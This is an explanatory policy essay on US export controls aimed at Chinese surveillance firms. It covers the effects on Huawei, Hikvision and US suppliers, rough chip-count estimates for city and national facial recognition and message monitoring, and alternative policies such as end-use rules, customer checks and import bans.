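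The export control that disrupted camera makers most may have been one aimed at Huawei. By common industry estimates, Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, designed more than half of the main chips in the world's networked security cameras. In 2020 the US cut Huawei off from the factories that made its chips. Camera makers had trouble finding parts for a time, but they kept producing cameras by using up their stocks and switching to other Chinese and Taiwanese chip designs.

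Listings also hurt American suppliers. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors studied US firms whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their profits and employment later fell too. The suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The study includes export controls of every kind, so those aimed at surveillance account for only part of these losses.

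Patent studies disagree about whether Chinese firms became more or less inventive after the US listed them for export controls. The US chose firms that were already large and successful, and Beijing increased its support for them at the same time, so it is hard to find similar unlisted firms for comparison. CloudWalk, a competitor, stayed unlisted for only a few months after the others were listed, and the pandemic began in that period.

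### How much computing does a city's facial recognition need?

Suppose a city has 100,000 cameras and its police store the faces of 10 million people. The system has to find the faces in each video, turn each face into a list of 512 numbers, and compare that list with the stored ones. The table uses deliberately generous assumptions about how much work this takes.

| Step | Assumption | Trillion operations per second |
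|---|---|---|
| Find faces | 5 images per camera per second, 100 billion operations each | 50,000 |
| Turn faces into numbers | 1 face per camera per second, 25 billion operations each | 2,500 |
| Search stored faces | 10 million comparisons per face, 1,000 operations each | 1,000 |
| Total | | 53,500 |

An H200 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations of this kind per second. If it achieves a fifth of that in practice, the city needs about 270 chips (53,500 ÷ 200). Checking 25 images a second instead of five would raise this to about 1,300. But many modern cameras find faces themselves and send only those to the police, and with such cameras the city would need about 18 chips. The estimate leaves out decompressing the video, which cheaper chips can do.

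Training a leading language model takes far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. About 160,000 H200s running at 40% of their top speed would need three months to perform that many. The city's 270 chips would need roughly 300 years.

The police don't need the newest chips either. About 4,100 of Nvidia's T4s, a 2018 chip well below the limits in the chip controls, could do the same work. Developing the software takes even less computing power. A firm would need one H200 for about three weeks to train a face-matching model on 260 million photos, going through them 20 times. Even 100 such training runs would need only 25 H200s for three months.

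The November 2026 rule would not stop a police supplier from renting this much computing abroad, because it applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H200s, nearly three times what the city needs. Chinese police would probably prefer to keep their footage in China anyway.

Chip controls matter more at national scale. Running the same system on 20 million cameras would take about 54,000 H200s if none of the processing happened on the cameras. Police would need more chips to read messages as well as match faces. If a language model the size of DeepSeek's V3 processed 10,000 tokens of text per person per day, including transcripts of phone calls, it would need about 430 chips for a city of 10 million people and about 60,000 for all of China.

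Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained only about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne. A national system for reading everyone's messages would therefore compete with China's AI companies for scarce chips. Export controls could delay this system or make it more selective. They would do much less to stop police from reading the messages of 100,000 known activists, which would take about four chips.

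### Do controls help or backfire?

Supporters of the listings can argue that they raise firms' costs and slow them down, even if they don't stop surveillance. A firm that has to redesign its products around new chips has less time to improve them. Listings also express a moral judgement, which may discourage foreign investors, universities and customers. The 2019 listing was partly meant to do this. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said it would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations".

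Critics reply that controls create demand for Chinese substitutes. A police force that would have bought an American database now pays a Chinese company to develop one, which the company can later sell to other governments. In this version of the loop, US policy creates some of the demand. The argument is plausible for software and ordinary chips, which Chinese companies can make. It is less convincing for the most advanced chips, because Chinese firms still struggle to make enough of them and Beijing was subsidising domestic production long before 2022.

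Another criticism is that a firm cut off from Western markets will depend more on the Chinese state. The accounts give mixed evidence. SenseTime relied more on state-backed investors when it listed, but later cut back its sales to cities. Hikvision came to rely more on overseas sales and newer products. So controls may have made the state a bigger investor without making it a bigger customer.

Controls probably work best before a country has suppliers of its own. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that China's ability to build these systems was originally "close to zero". A ban in 2005 might therefore have delayed the systems by years. By 2019 China had Hikvision, SenseTime and dozens of competitors, and the US was trying to deny them parts they could increasingly buy elsewhere.

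### Other ways to weaken the loop

An end-use rule would require a licence for any product, even a server, if the seller knows that police will use it for mass surveillance. It would cover the general-purpose equipment that Chinese police bought from American companies. But sellers often don't know who the end user is, because many products reach the police through systems integrators, and a seller could also choose not to ask.

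Governments can respond by requiring companies to check their buyers. In 2018 Landasoft opened cloud accounts with Amazon and, through a self-service website, with Microsoft. Amazon said Landasoft used its services very little and not for the Xinjiang crackdown. A basic check would have shown that Landasoft supplied police software in Xinjiang. The November 2026 rule already requires data centres with Chinese customers to find out who uses their chips, so a similar duty to check surveillance customers looks feasible.

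Limits on research ties would address a smaller problem. In 2021, researchers from IBM and the US Army were listed as co-authors of a video analysis study with a Chinese police researcher who worked at a sanctioned company. The Army said the police researcher joined only after its own researcher had finished work on the study. A ban on joint work with police bodies would be easy to justify, but a ban on working with Chinese computer scientists in general would deprive American laboratories of talent and do little to slow the spread of published ideas.

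Import bans reduce what surveillance firms earn abroad. US federal agencies cannot buy Hikvision or Dahua cameras, and since 2022 the US has refused to approve new models for uses such as guarding government buildings. In 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business. If Hikvision keeps spending about an eighth of its revenue on research, each RMB1 billion of lost sales removes about RMB125 million from its research budget. But Hikvision can replace those sales in countries with no ban.

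Democracies have the most control over their own exporters. American companies were by far the largest foreign suppliers to China's police, and suppliers outside China account for most recorded surveillance AI deals worldwide. If only the US restricted exports, companies from other countries could still supply Chinese police. Japanese, Korean and German firms have also sold or marketed products to them. Voluntary limits are often narrow. Thermo Fisher, an American biotechnology company, stopped selling DNA kits in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024 but still promotes them to police elsewhere in China.

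Governments could also stop helping companies make such sales. For more than a decade, the US Commerce Department's trade promotion service helped American companies find security and police customers in China, according to Biometric Update. Ending this kind of help doesn't require licences, inspections or agreement with other countries.
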